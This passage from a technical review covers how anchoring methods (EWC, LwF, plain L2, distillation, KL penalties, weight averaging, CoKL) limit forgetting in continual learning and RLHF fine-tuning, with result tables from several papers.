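| Synaptic Intelligence | 57.3 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| LwF | 67.0 | −11.1 | 8.3 |
| Training on all tasks together | 73.0 | +1.8 | 72.5 |

In the task-incremental test, LwF lost about 11 points to forgetting but still finished well ahead of EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, so it must have learned the tasks better to begin with. The other two methods kept nearly everything they learned. Based on these figures, someone who wants one network to do many tasks would choose LwF. EWC might be preferable if the main goal is to keep what a model already does, although part of its advantage in retention comes from restraining the network more.

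Rabie and colleagues also tried an output anchor on stored inputs from old tasks. Replaying old signals with their correct labels gave a task-incremental F1 of 66.9, and adding a distillation penalty on the same signals raised it to 71.7. The old model's probabilities evidently contain useful information that the labels lack.

### The effect of pretraining

All the networks so far learned their features during the experiment. Fine-tuning a large model starts from features that are already good, and Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) found in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* that this can reverse the ranking.

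They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, kept no old images, and tested an 18-layer network class-incrementally. One set of runs began with random weights, the other with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They used distillation on the new images, as in LwF, and then added a second anchor. Their feature anchor penalised squared changes in the network's intermediate activations. The table reports final accuracy in percent. Local forgetting is the average number of percentage points by which accuracy on a task falls after the network has learned it, when the network chooses only among that task's ten classes.

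| Anchors | From scratch, accuracy | From scratch, local forgetting | Pretrained, accuracy | Pretrained, local forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 63.4 | 8.5 | 67.6 |
| Distillation | 25.2 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 34.3 |
| Distillation and feature anchor | 19.1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Distillation and EWC | 22.7 | 7.8 | 31.1 | 12.2 |
| Distillation and plain L2 | 21.6 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 15.0 |

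When the network was trained from scratch, distillation alone gave the highest accuracy of any anchor, but training on all the classes together did better, at 56.2%. Adding EWC cut local forgetting by more than two thirds but left the network less able to learn new classes, so its final accuracy fell. When the network was pretrained, adding either weight anchor reduced forgetting and raised accuracy, with plain L2 bringing it nine points above distillation alone.

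Smith and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much the network needs to change. A network that starts from random weights has to build new features for new classes, and a weight anchor hinders this. Pretrained features already suit the new classes, so the network can learn them with small changes that the anchor allows. Two further measurements support this explanation. Pretraining greatly improved accuracy on the newest task, but it hardly affected how closely the network's activations on first-task images matched those from right after it learned that task. Pretraining thus seems to have helped by making the weight anchors interfere less with new learning, not by making them better at preserving old learning.

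The experiment shows that adding a weight anchor to an output anchor can help, but not that one can replace the other. In the CIFAR-100 comparison with pretraining, Smith and colleagues always combined the weight anchors with distillation. They reported EWC alone only for training from scratch, where it scored 7.7%, slightly below training with no anchor.

Much of the gap between EWC's 7.7% and distillation's 25.2% came from the classifier head. A standard head uses softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the probability of one class lowers the others. If training shows only new classes, it pushes the old classes' logits down until the network stops predicting them. EWC restrains the weights without correcting this bias, whereas distillation acts on the old outputs directly. Smith and colleagues also tried replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision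 for each class. The combination of distillation and EWC scored 22.7% with this change and 7.3% without it.

A language model keeps the same set of output tokens when a developer fine-tunes it, so this failure has no close counterpart in language models and is a poor reason to expect weight anchors to fail on them.

Smith and colleagues also chose the strength of each anchor separately for the two kinds of starting weights, using a short sequence of tasks, so the starting weights were not the only thing that changed. With pretraining, they made plain L2 a fifth as strong as without it, EWC ten times as strong and distillation five times as strong. A looser L2 anchor would by itself allow more learning. Plain L2's lead over EWC is less certain than its lead over distillation. Elsewhere, the paper reports results for the same set-ups of 34.4% for distillation with L2, 32.5% for distillation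 with EWC and 24.9% for distillation alone.

Smith and colleagues then tested the anchors on ImageNet-R, using a vision transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model. The classifier learned 200 classes in ten tasks. For plain L2 and EWC, they trained the matrices that compute the attention layers' queries, keys and values, and froze most of the rest.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Global forgetting (points) |
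|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning with an improved head | 48.9 | 9.8 |
| EWC | 64.7 | 1.6 |
| LwF.MC | 66.7 | 3.5 |
| Plain L2 | 76.1 | 1.7 |
| Training on all classes together | 77.1 | – |

LwF.MC is LwF with the yes-or-no decisions. Global forgetting measures the fall in accuracy when the network has to choose among all the classes it has learned so far. Here plain L2, without distillation, came within about a point of training on everything together. It also beat several methods that freeze the network and learn small added inputs called prompts. The best of these methods scored 75.5%. Improving the head again made a large difference, adding 39 points before any anchor was applied. Smith and colleagues describe the improved head and the restriction to attention matrices for their own methods. LwF.MC may have lacked them, which could partly explain its nine-point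 deficit.

Plain L2 and EWC forgot almost equally little, so the gap between them must come from EWC learning less well. Plain L2 held the network near its pretrained weights from the first task. EWC started only with the second, because it estimated its Fisher values from the tasks in the sequence and had none until the first was finished. By then the network could have lost some of the pretrained features that later tasks needed. Someone fine-tuning a chatbot could avoid this problem by estimating the Fisher values before training starts. The result is therefore evidence for anchoring to the pretrained weights early, but only weak evidence against weighting by importance.

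LibContinual's results do not show whether the reversal holds more widely, because the EWC and LwF runs in its single-pass comparison started from scratch. But Li and colleagues argue that restraining all the weights of a pretrained model often works poorly because it limits the model's ability to adapt, and they recommend restraining small added modules instead. Smith and colleagues also got their best result by restraining a small part of the network and freezing the rest.

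### Feature anchors and knowledge from pretraining

Smith and colleagues measured how well a network kept the classes it learned during the experiment. They did not measure how much of its ImageNet knowledge it lost, which is closer to what someone fine-tuning a general model would worry about. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, studied this kind of loss in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions.

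CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned it on one classification dataset at a time and used a linear probe to measure how much it forgot about others. Before and after fine-tuning, they froze the image encoder, trained a new linear classifier on its features for a second dataset, and recorded the accuracy. They counted a drop in accuracy as forgetting. For instance, if fine-tuning on satellite images lowered the probe's accuracy on traffic signs from 90% to 80%, they would count ten percentage points of forgetting.

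They compared six existing fine-tuning methods on ten datasets, including cars, textures, traffic signs and satellite images. All six caused forgetting. After fine-tuning on satellite images, accuracy on the other datasets was almost always below its original level throughout training. The only exception was the texture dataset, in a run that used a plain L2 anchor and a classifier head they had trained beforehand. Plain L2 forgot less than the other existing methods, which agrees with Smith and colleagues' result that plain L2 suits pretrained networks.

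Mukhoti and colleagues then moved the anchor from the weights to the features. Their method, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' features for the same image. It led to less forgetting than plain L2 while matching the other methods on the new task, so it did not reduce forgetting simply by learning less. The method worked when it preserved features from several depths of the network, but preserving only the last layer's features helped little. LDIFS also led to less forgetting than five classic continual-learning methods on three sequences of three tasks each. Researchers have since tried it on language models as a defence against emergent misalignment.

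Smith and colleagues had found the opposite for their feature anchor, which lowered accuracy whenever they added it to distillation. The two anchors hold different layers, and the tests differ even more. Smith and colleagues used the network's own head, which was biased because it had been trained one task at a time. A linear probe replaces the head, so it measures only the features, which are what a feature anchor protects. Smith and colleagues' figures for the feature anchor also vary, with 19.1% in one comparison from scratch and 12.4% in another.

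LDIFS is relevant to coverage because it compares the two models only on the fine-tuning images, while the probe tests them on other datasets. It could not have beaten plain L2, which restrains the weights for every input, if agreement on satellite pictures did not carry over to cars or traffic signs. In CLIP, at least, matching a pretrained model's internal features on a narrow set of images preserves a useful amount of what it can recognise elsewhere. On the scrambled digits, however, matching outputs on unrelated inputs preserved almost nothing. LDIFS may have done better because it used natural photographs and a pretrained model, and perhaps also because it matched thousands of internal values instead of a handful of output probabilities.

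### What accuracy leaves out

Mukhoti and colleagues chose the linear probe over a test that is closer to how people use CLIP. Without extra training, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its encoding with those of possible captions. Fine-tuning only the image encoder can spoil this comparison by moving the images' features away from those of the matching text. A linear probe trains a new classifier, which adjusts to the shift. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore argue that a fall in caption-matching accuracy can overstate how much the model has forgotten.

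Their argument holds for capabilities, but for dispositions the shift is part of what changed. A probe shows that the features still contain the information, while caption matching shows how the model uses it by default. Language models can have the same discrepancy. In DataShield's experiments, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning, although a linear probe would still have separated those requests from harmless ones.

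Ordinary test accuracy has a related limitation, because it measures only whether each answer is correct. Two classifiers that each get 90% of the old images right can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different images. The newer classifier could also become far more confident in its mistakes, or start mistaking wolves for dogs instead of dogs for wolves, without any change in accuracy. An output anchor penalises such changes on its anchor inputs, but a comparison based on accuracy doesn't measure how well it prevents them. Nor does accuracy measure how well a weight anchor preserves the network's response to images that belong to none of its classes, because none of these tests contains such images.

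## Experiments on language models after RLHF

During RLHF, a language model can get worse at tasks the training doesn't reward, such as translation or reading comprehension. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. A high tax gives users a reason to prefer a capable model that nobody has trained to behave well. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty that anchors the model to a reference model, so the tax also indicates how much forgetting the penalty fails to prevent.

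### A stronger KL term or more pretraining text

OpenAI tried two remedies for the tax in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors, then applied reinforcement learning on its customers' prompts, with β at 0.02. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

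| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF lowered the model's scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, despite the KL term. OpenAI looked for a remedy using a smaller model, with 1.3 billion weights. Raising the KL coefficient β to as much as 2, a hundred times the usual value, never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. Using GPT-3 as the reference model, instead of the model from which reinforcement learning started, made little difference.

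Mixing in pretraining text worked better. OpenAI added this term to the objective that training maximises:

γ · average of ln Q(x) over pretraining texts x

With γ at 20 or more, the small model's SQuAD and DROP scores recovered. OpenAI chose 27.8 for all sizes. The reward fell slightly, but human ratings hardly changed. The remedy used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode and doubled the training time. But when OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on both tests fell just below GPT-3's.

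The added term is replay, not an anchor, because it doesn't involve a reference model. It trains the network to predict text that people wrote, regardless of what GPT-3 would have predicted. An anchor would preserve GPT-3's bad predictions, whereas replay would correct them, so a model trained with replay can end up better than the original, as this one did on HellaSwag. The term minimises the forward KL from the pretraining text's distribution to the model's. If GPT-3 had generated the text, the same term would be an output anchor much like LwF.

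OpenAI's comparison therefore changed the target, the direction of the KL and the inputs all at once. The inputs may explain much of the result. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. A KL term on those prompts does little to constrain how the model extracts a number from a passage, whereas web text contains many passages and numbers.

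Preserving the small model's performance with the KL term was also harder than the experiment suggests. The model's SQuAD score was 58.9 before any fine-tuning, 46.6 after training on demonstrations and 48.1 after RLHF. The demonstrations model is a separately trained baseline, so it only approximates the starting point for reinforcement learning, but much of the loss probably occurred before the KL term took effect. The term would then have had to reverse that earlier loss, and could do so only through prompts that rarely resembled the test.

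Replay restored some of GPT-3's other behavior along with its abilities. CrowS-Pairs, one of the tests OpenAI used for social bias, compares the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. The score is 1 if the model has no preference within the pairs and 0 if it is certain. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.410, RLHF lowered this to 0.326, and replay returned it to 0.413. When an instruction to be respectful preceded the sentences, the same three models scored 0.362, 0.270 and 0.243, so replay did not reverse the drop. Replay may have helped only without the instruction because bare sentences resemble pretraining text, while instructions resemble customers' prompts.

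Restoring a model's earlier behavior can also undo improvements from RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 52% after RLHF and 29% after RLHF with replay. The small model thus lost about 70% of its improvement with replay. The largest model lost only about 13% of its improvement, falling from 75% to 69%.

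### Comparing anchors by reward and forgetting

OpenAI didn't try a weight anchor. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues compared several kinds of restraint on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights and public pretraining data. They first trained it to follow instructions, then used the result as both the reference model and the baseline for measuring forgetting. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's small model, because any measured forgetting must come from the later training.

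Most of the experiments used rejection sampling instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round, the language model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the language model was trained on those. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while performance on translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so a developer who tested only that skill early in training would have concluded that training had not weakened the model's other abilities.

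Lin and colleagues then compared these ways of reducing the loss:

- Early stopping, after two, four, six or eight rounds.
- A plain L2 anchor, and an L1 anchor, which penalises the absolute size of each weight's change, with five strengths of each.
- Distillation, which penalised squared differences between the outputs of the trained and reference models, with three strengths.
- LoRA, which confines the change to low-rank corrections.
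- Weight averaging, which blends the weights from before and after RLHF once training is over.
- A moving average of the weights during training.

The paper plots each method's reward against its scores on the older tasks, but doesn't include a table of scores. Every method reduced forgetting and gave up some reward. Weight averaging had the best trade-off, ahead of nearly all the other methods across the settings tested, including both the weight anchors and the output anchor. The paper describes no clear winner between L2 and distillation, so the experiment doesn't favour either kind of penalty.

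The distillation result is weak evidence about the KL term in RLHF. For these comparisons, Lin and colleagues collected the best responses from an earlier run and trained the reference model on them, adding each penalty in turn. The output anchor therefore compared the two models on text chosen in advance, as LwF does, rather than on text the model was generating as it trained. Lin and colleagues also tried only three penalty strengths, from 0.00001 to 0.1, whereas averaging allows any number of blends without retraining.

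They tested the KL term separately, using PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging reduced it much more at the same reward. They could not include weaker penalties in this comparison because below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, suddenly refusing to answer or breaking off in mid-sentence. In more than 20 runs, a β of 0.05 gave better final models than any lower value. The KL term thus kept training stable long enough to produce a model worth averaging, which averaging cannot do.

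Lin and colleagues also tried replay, with up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. OpenAI's largest model trained with replay beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but stayed about two points behind it on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, and three points behind on translation.

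Replay may fall short on some tasks partly because it can cover so little of the old data, whereas averaging the weights doesn't require any. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so replaying four times as much pretraining data covers 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining data. (The paper gives even lower percentages, which don't match its token counts.) A skill that appears rarely in pretraining text will barely appear in such a sample.

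### Weight averaging as an anchor

Averaging adds no penalty to the loss, but it does pull the model back towards the reference weights. With θ* for the reference weights and θ for the weights after training, it produces

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ* + α · θ

Interpolating between the reference and trained weights gives the reference model at α = 0 and the trained model at α = 1. In between, every weight keeps the same fraction of its change from training. A plain L2 anchor instead lets some weights move further than others if the new task requires it.

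Suppose training without an anchor would move two weights from 0 to 1, and the new loss has a curvature of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. An L2 anchor with λ = 1 leaves each weight at h/(h + 1), where h is the curvature, so the weights end at 0.8 and 0.2 and the new loss is 0.16. Averaging the starting weights with those from unanchored training, in proportions that give the same overall distance from the start, puts both weights at 0.58 and gives a new loss of 0.37.

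Whatever the new loss, if training with an L2 anchor finds the optimum, no other weights at the same distance from the reference or closer can have a lower new loss, because their total loss would then be lower too. But Lin and colleagues found that averaging had the better trade-off. If their L2 runs came near the optimum, the averaged models must have forgotten less without being any closer to the reference. Squared distance between weights would then be a poor guide to forgetting in language models. The argument isn't conclusive, because training minimised the error in imitating good responses rather than maximising reward, and the five anchor strengths tested may not have included the best one.

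The advantage over the KL term is just as puzzling in theory. Take a model that chooses among a fixed set of responses, with logits that depend linearly on its weights. Averaging the weights then averages the logits, which gives each response a probability proportional to

P(y)^(1 − α) · Q(y)^α

If RLHF has reached its optimum, Q(y) is proportional to P(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and the expression becomes P(y) · exp(α · r(y)/β), which is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength β/α. Averaging halfway after training at β = 0.1 would give the same model as training at β = 0.2, so averaging could not beat a search over β. Averaging's success with PPO must therefore come from differences between these assumptions and practice: logits aren't linear in the weights, models generate one token at a time, and training stops short of the optimum or moves away from it.

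Lin and colleagues propose an explanation based on features, the patterns a network detects in its input. In their simplified classifier, each feature is unreliable, and using more of them makes a model more accurate. If two models for similar tasks use n features each and share m of them, their average is as accurate as a model with 2n²/(n + m) features. Two models with 100 features each, half of them shared, would average to the equivalent of one with about 133. Averaging gains nothing if the models share all their features or if the tasks have no classes in common.

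If so, averaging should help most in the early layers, where different language tasks probably need similar features, such as representations of words. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, the reward and the scores on older tasks both went up, which a simple trade-off between old and new learning would not produce. They found the same pattern in models trained with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

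They built on this by giving the early, middle and late layers their own blending ratios, chosen to keep the reward high. The method slightly improved two published models with seven billion weights, both of which their developers had trained with DPO:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
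| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

DPO's objective comes from the same KL-penalised problem as RLHF, so the model already had an output anchor, and averaging still improved it slightly. The table gives no margin of error for the gains. The average blending ratio was 0.2, which Lin and colleagues recommend in general. By their formula, such a model keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights. It is surprising that so small a share could produce the whole benefit, so anyone copying the setting would do well to check which of the two models it favours.

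All the older tasks in these experiments measure capabilities. Averaging might preserve dispositions equally well, but it doesn't distinguish dispositions a developer wants to keep from those RLHF was meant to remove. If the reference model complied with dangerous requests and RLHF taught it to refuse, averaging the two models restores some of the compliance. Lin and colleagues' reward included harmlessness, so a large loss of refusals should have lowered the average reward, but a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

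Other methods pull the weights back during training. In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, which keeps a moving average of the model's recent weights. At intervals it replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from the original weights. The model loses some progress at each reset but recovers quickly, and they reported higher reward and less drift than with a KL penalty. Lin and colleagues cite this work for the moving-average method they tested, which did worse than blending the weights once at the end of training.

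WARP (Google DeepMind, 2024) combines weight averaging with a KL penalty. Its reference is a moving average of the model being trained, so the anchor follows the model slowly instead of staying fixed. WARP then merges several separately trained models, blends the result back towards the starting weights, and uses the blend as the starting point for the next round. In experiments with Gemma models, the paper reports higher reward at a given KL from the original model. The experiments measured distance by outputs, but the method reduced it partly by moving the weights back towards their starting values, so an anchor need not use the same measure of distance that a developer ultimately cares about.

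### Anchoring only the correct answers

A KL term can also hold back the new learning. If the reference model answers a mathematics problem correctly 30% of the time, a penalty for leaving the reference model is partly a penalty for being right more often. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the useful part of the penalty from this cost. Let Z be the reference model's probability of giving a correct answer. Then

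forward KL = KL of the correct/incorrect split + Z · KL among correct answers + (1 − Z) · KL among incorrect answers

The paper's method, CoKL, keeps only the KL among correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 20% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. A trained model that gives the first solution 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time preserves their two-to-one ratio, so its CoKL penalty is zero. Its full reverse KL is 1.2 nats, and its full forward KL is infinite.

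The paper proves that with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the optimum under CoKL is always correct, while a full KL penalty in either direction leaves some errors. How many it leaves depends on β. For a reference model that is right 30% of the time, the formulas give:

| β | Correct at the optimum, forward KL | Correct at the optimum, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
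| 0.1 | 93% | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 99.93% | 100% to any practical precision |

In theory, a reverse KL penalty at commonly used strengths therefore reduces correctness by a negligible amount. Any real loss would have to come from slower learning or from trying fewer new approaches, which the theorem doesn't address.

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics and then on general chat. The reference model was the checkpoint from the end of the mathematics training. Unlike the KL term in ordinary RLHF, the anchors applied only to mathematics prompts, drawn from a stored set of up to 512, and not to chat prompts. The mathematics score is the average percentage accuracy on three tests, and the chat score comes from a reward model.

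| Method | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No anchor | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Forward KL on correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
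| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without an anchor, the smallest model lost 91% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 20%. Forgetting was a serious problem even though these runs used reinforcement learning throughout.

CoKL and full forward KL preserved mathematical ability almost equally well, with scores less than a point apart at every model size. CoKL scored higher in chat, by about seven points with the smallest model and by between one and two points with the others. The narrower penalty thus interfered less with learning the new task, as its designers intended. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

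The direction of the KL penalty made a larger difference than CoKL's refinement. Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability than reverse KL at all three model sizes, and reverse KL left the largest model far worse at mathematics than using no anchor did. That result probably reflects poor tuning, because the researchers chose β using only the middle model, and the best value for reverse KL was the lowest they tried, 0.001. But the two penalties also use different text. With forward KL, the new model trains on answers that the old model wrote before chat training began, so it keeps seeing solutions that it may have stopped producing. Reverse KL uses the new model's own answers, which no longer contain the lost solutions. When the researchers removed the old model's answers from CoKL, nearly all of its protection disappeared.

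Forward KL in this form is close to replay, but uses the old model's answers instead of the original data. It succeeded where OpenAI's stronger KL penalty had failed, though it had the advantage of prompts from the task it was meant to protect. The two experiments suggest that a developer should choose prompts that represent the old behaviour before tuning β.

CoKL would be hard to apply to most dispositions, because it needs a program that can mark answers right or wrong. Even with such a program, training can remove a good habit, because CoKL frees up for new learning the probability of any answer that isn't marked right. For example, if a model says "I don't know" to 30% of hard problems, those replies count as incorrect, and CoKL lets training replace them with confident answers without a penalty. A full KL term would penalise that change.

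### Moving the reference model, or dropping the term

Developers who train models to reason through mathematics and programming problems have often weakened or dropped the KL term. DAPO, a widely used open recipe, leaves it out, and the CoKL paper explains such omissions as a way to encourage exploration. Other developers keep the term but periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. DeepSeek did this when training its R1 reasoning model, and so did Nvidia in ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training. Nvidia explained that as the model moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty comes to dominate the loss and improvement stops.

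Resetting the reference amounts to weakening the penalty. At the optimum, one stage of training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the result becomes the new reference, a second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β). Two stages at β therefore have the same optimum as one stage at β/2, and k stages the same as one at β/k. In the earlier example of responses A and B, one stage at β = 1 raises the probability of B from 10% to 23%, and a second raises it to 45%, which is what β = 0.5 gives in one stage. Gradually lowering β could reach the same optimum, so in theory the two approaches differ only in how smoothly training gets there.

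Resetting the reference model also changes which behaviour the KL penalty preserves. If a chatbot used to add a safety warning to 5% of its replies and the first stage of training cuts that to 1%, the new reference model gives warnings 1% of the time. From then on, the KL term penalises a return to 5%. A developer who uses resets to keep reasoning scores rising should therefore also keep the original model and compare the final model with it.

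Published recipes show what worked for developers, but they can't isolate the effect of the KL term. A recipe without the term usually also differs from one with it in its data, its reward, the length of training and the limits on each update, and developers seldom publish runs in which only the KL term changes. The difference in reward is especially important because much of the original case for the KL term was that a learned reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. A program that checks a numerical answer has little or none of this weakness, so success without the term in mathematics is little evidence that it is safe to drop when the reward is a learned model of human preferences.

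Scores in mathematics and programming also wouldn't show whether a model had changed how often it flatters users or admits uncertainty. Even if such habits survived training without a KL term, something else might have preserved them. Small learning rates and limits on each update also keep a model near its starting point, and training on the model's own samples can too.

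## Measurements of which kind of change goes with forgetting

An anchor limits some kind of change, so it helps to know which kinds accompany forgetting. Several groups have fine-tuned models with a weak anchor or none, measured how far the weights or outputs moved, and compared this with how much the models forgot.

### Movement in weights and movement in outputs

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, checked how well changes in a network's weights reflect changes in its outputs. They measured the distance between the outputs of two versions of a network by giving both the same images and averaging the squared differences between their output probabilities. A few hundred images were generally enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent.

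They then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tracked both distances. A given movement of the weights went with a larger change in the outputs early in training than later, and the ratio of output change to weight movement settled only around the time that test error stopped improving. For most of training, the passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. A plain L2 anchor of fixed strength therefore permits different amounts of output change at different stages. This may matter less for a model that has finished its original training, since the ratio had settled by then, but Benjamin and colleagues did not measure the ratio during fine-tuning on a new task.

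Benjamin and colleagues also tested an output anchor on eight tasks of scrambled digits. It compared the network's current outputs with its old ones on 1,024 stored images, split equally among the earlier tasks. After the eighth task, the output anchor had preserved more accuracy on the first task than either EWC or retraining on the same stored images with their labels. Synaptic Intelligence, which stores no images, preserved even more. The comparison somewhat favours the output anchor, because they searched for its best strength but ran the two weight anchors with their published settings.

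### Which distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting and looked for the measure of distance from the original model that best predicts it. They compared two ways of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere, often from a stronger model. On-policy reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their reinforcement learning setup gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and had no KL term.

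They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model with seven billion weights to pick up a can. They ran each method with many settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting as a fall in the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks and in the robot's ability to open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones, and this trade-off was steepest in mathematics.

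Testing many possible predictors takes hundreds of runs, so the tests used a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. It then trained further on digits alone, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different output distributions therefore achieve perfect accuracy, much as many different essays can answer the same question. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

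For each measure of change, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. A perfect predictor would score 1.

| Change between the original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Squared differences in probability | 0.56 |
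| Weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest stretch of any direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, squared changes | 0.55 |
| Activations, absolute changes | 0.52 |

Both directions of KL tracked forgetting far better than any measure of the weights. But squared differences in probability, essentially the distance that Benjamin and colleagues used, did no better than the Fisher-weighted distance. So the choice of output measure also matters. KL may do better because it compares probabilities by their ratio. If a label's probability falls from 2% to 0.01%, the squared difference is 0.0004, while the label's term in the forward KL is 0.11.

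The Fisher-weighted distance tracked forgetting poorly, even though Shenfeld and colleagues estimated its Fisher values on the old task's inputs and measured KL only on the new task's. The weights had probably moved too far for the Fisher approximation to hold.

For the language model, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They give the full ranking only for the small network, a three-layer classifier, so the evidence that KL predicts forgetting much better than weight movement comes mainly from that network.

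Part of the high R² could come from differences in how much training each network had. The runs covered learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001 and included networks saved partway through training. Training longer or at a higher learning rate tends to increase both KL and forgetting. But it also moves the weights further, so differences in training cannot explain why KL predicted forgetting so much better than weight distance did.

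Shenfeld and colleagues also examined a popular explanation that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a number format that keeps so few digits that small updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse.

### Why KL on the new task could predict losses on old ones

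It is odd that a measurement on digits predicts errors on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation, but mention two possible causes, interference between internal representations and limited capacity.

For small movements, the mathematics suggests one condition under which it would work. If d is the change in the weights, then

KL on the new task ≈ ½ · dᵀF_new d

rise in the old loss ≈ ½ · dᵀF_old d

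where F_new and F_old are the Fisher matrices for the two tasks' inputs. The second approximation is the one behind EWC. If both tasks depend on the same directions in the shared layers, the two matrices are roughly proportional, and a movement that changes the new outputs a great deal also damages the old task. In the small network, the training steps that caused the largest KL on the digits did tend to point in directions that raised the loss on clothing.

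This reasoning fails when the tasks depend on different directions, as with the chatbot whose weight w₂ mattered only for distressed users. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task, but the limit depends on KL measured on that task's inputs, so KL measured on the new task doesn't provide the same guarantee.

ParityMNIST may also exaggerate the link, because the network used the same ten outputs for digits and for types of clothing. In one version of supervised fine-tuning, every even digit was labeled 0 and every odd digit 1. This pushes down the other eight outputs, which the network needs for clothing, and forward KL on the digits measures this suppression. An extra input indicated whether an image showed a digit or clothing, so the network could have handled the two separately, but the shared outputs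 probably strengthened the correlation.

### On-policy training as an implicit output anchor

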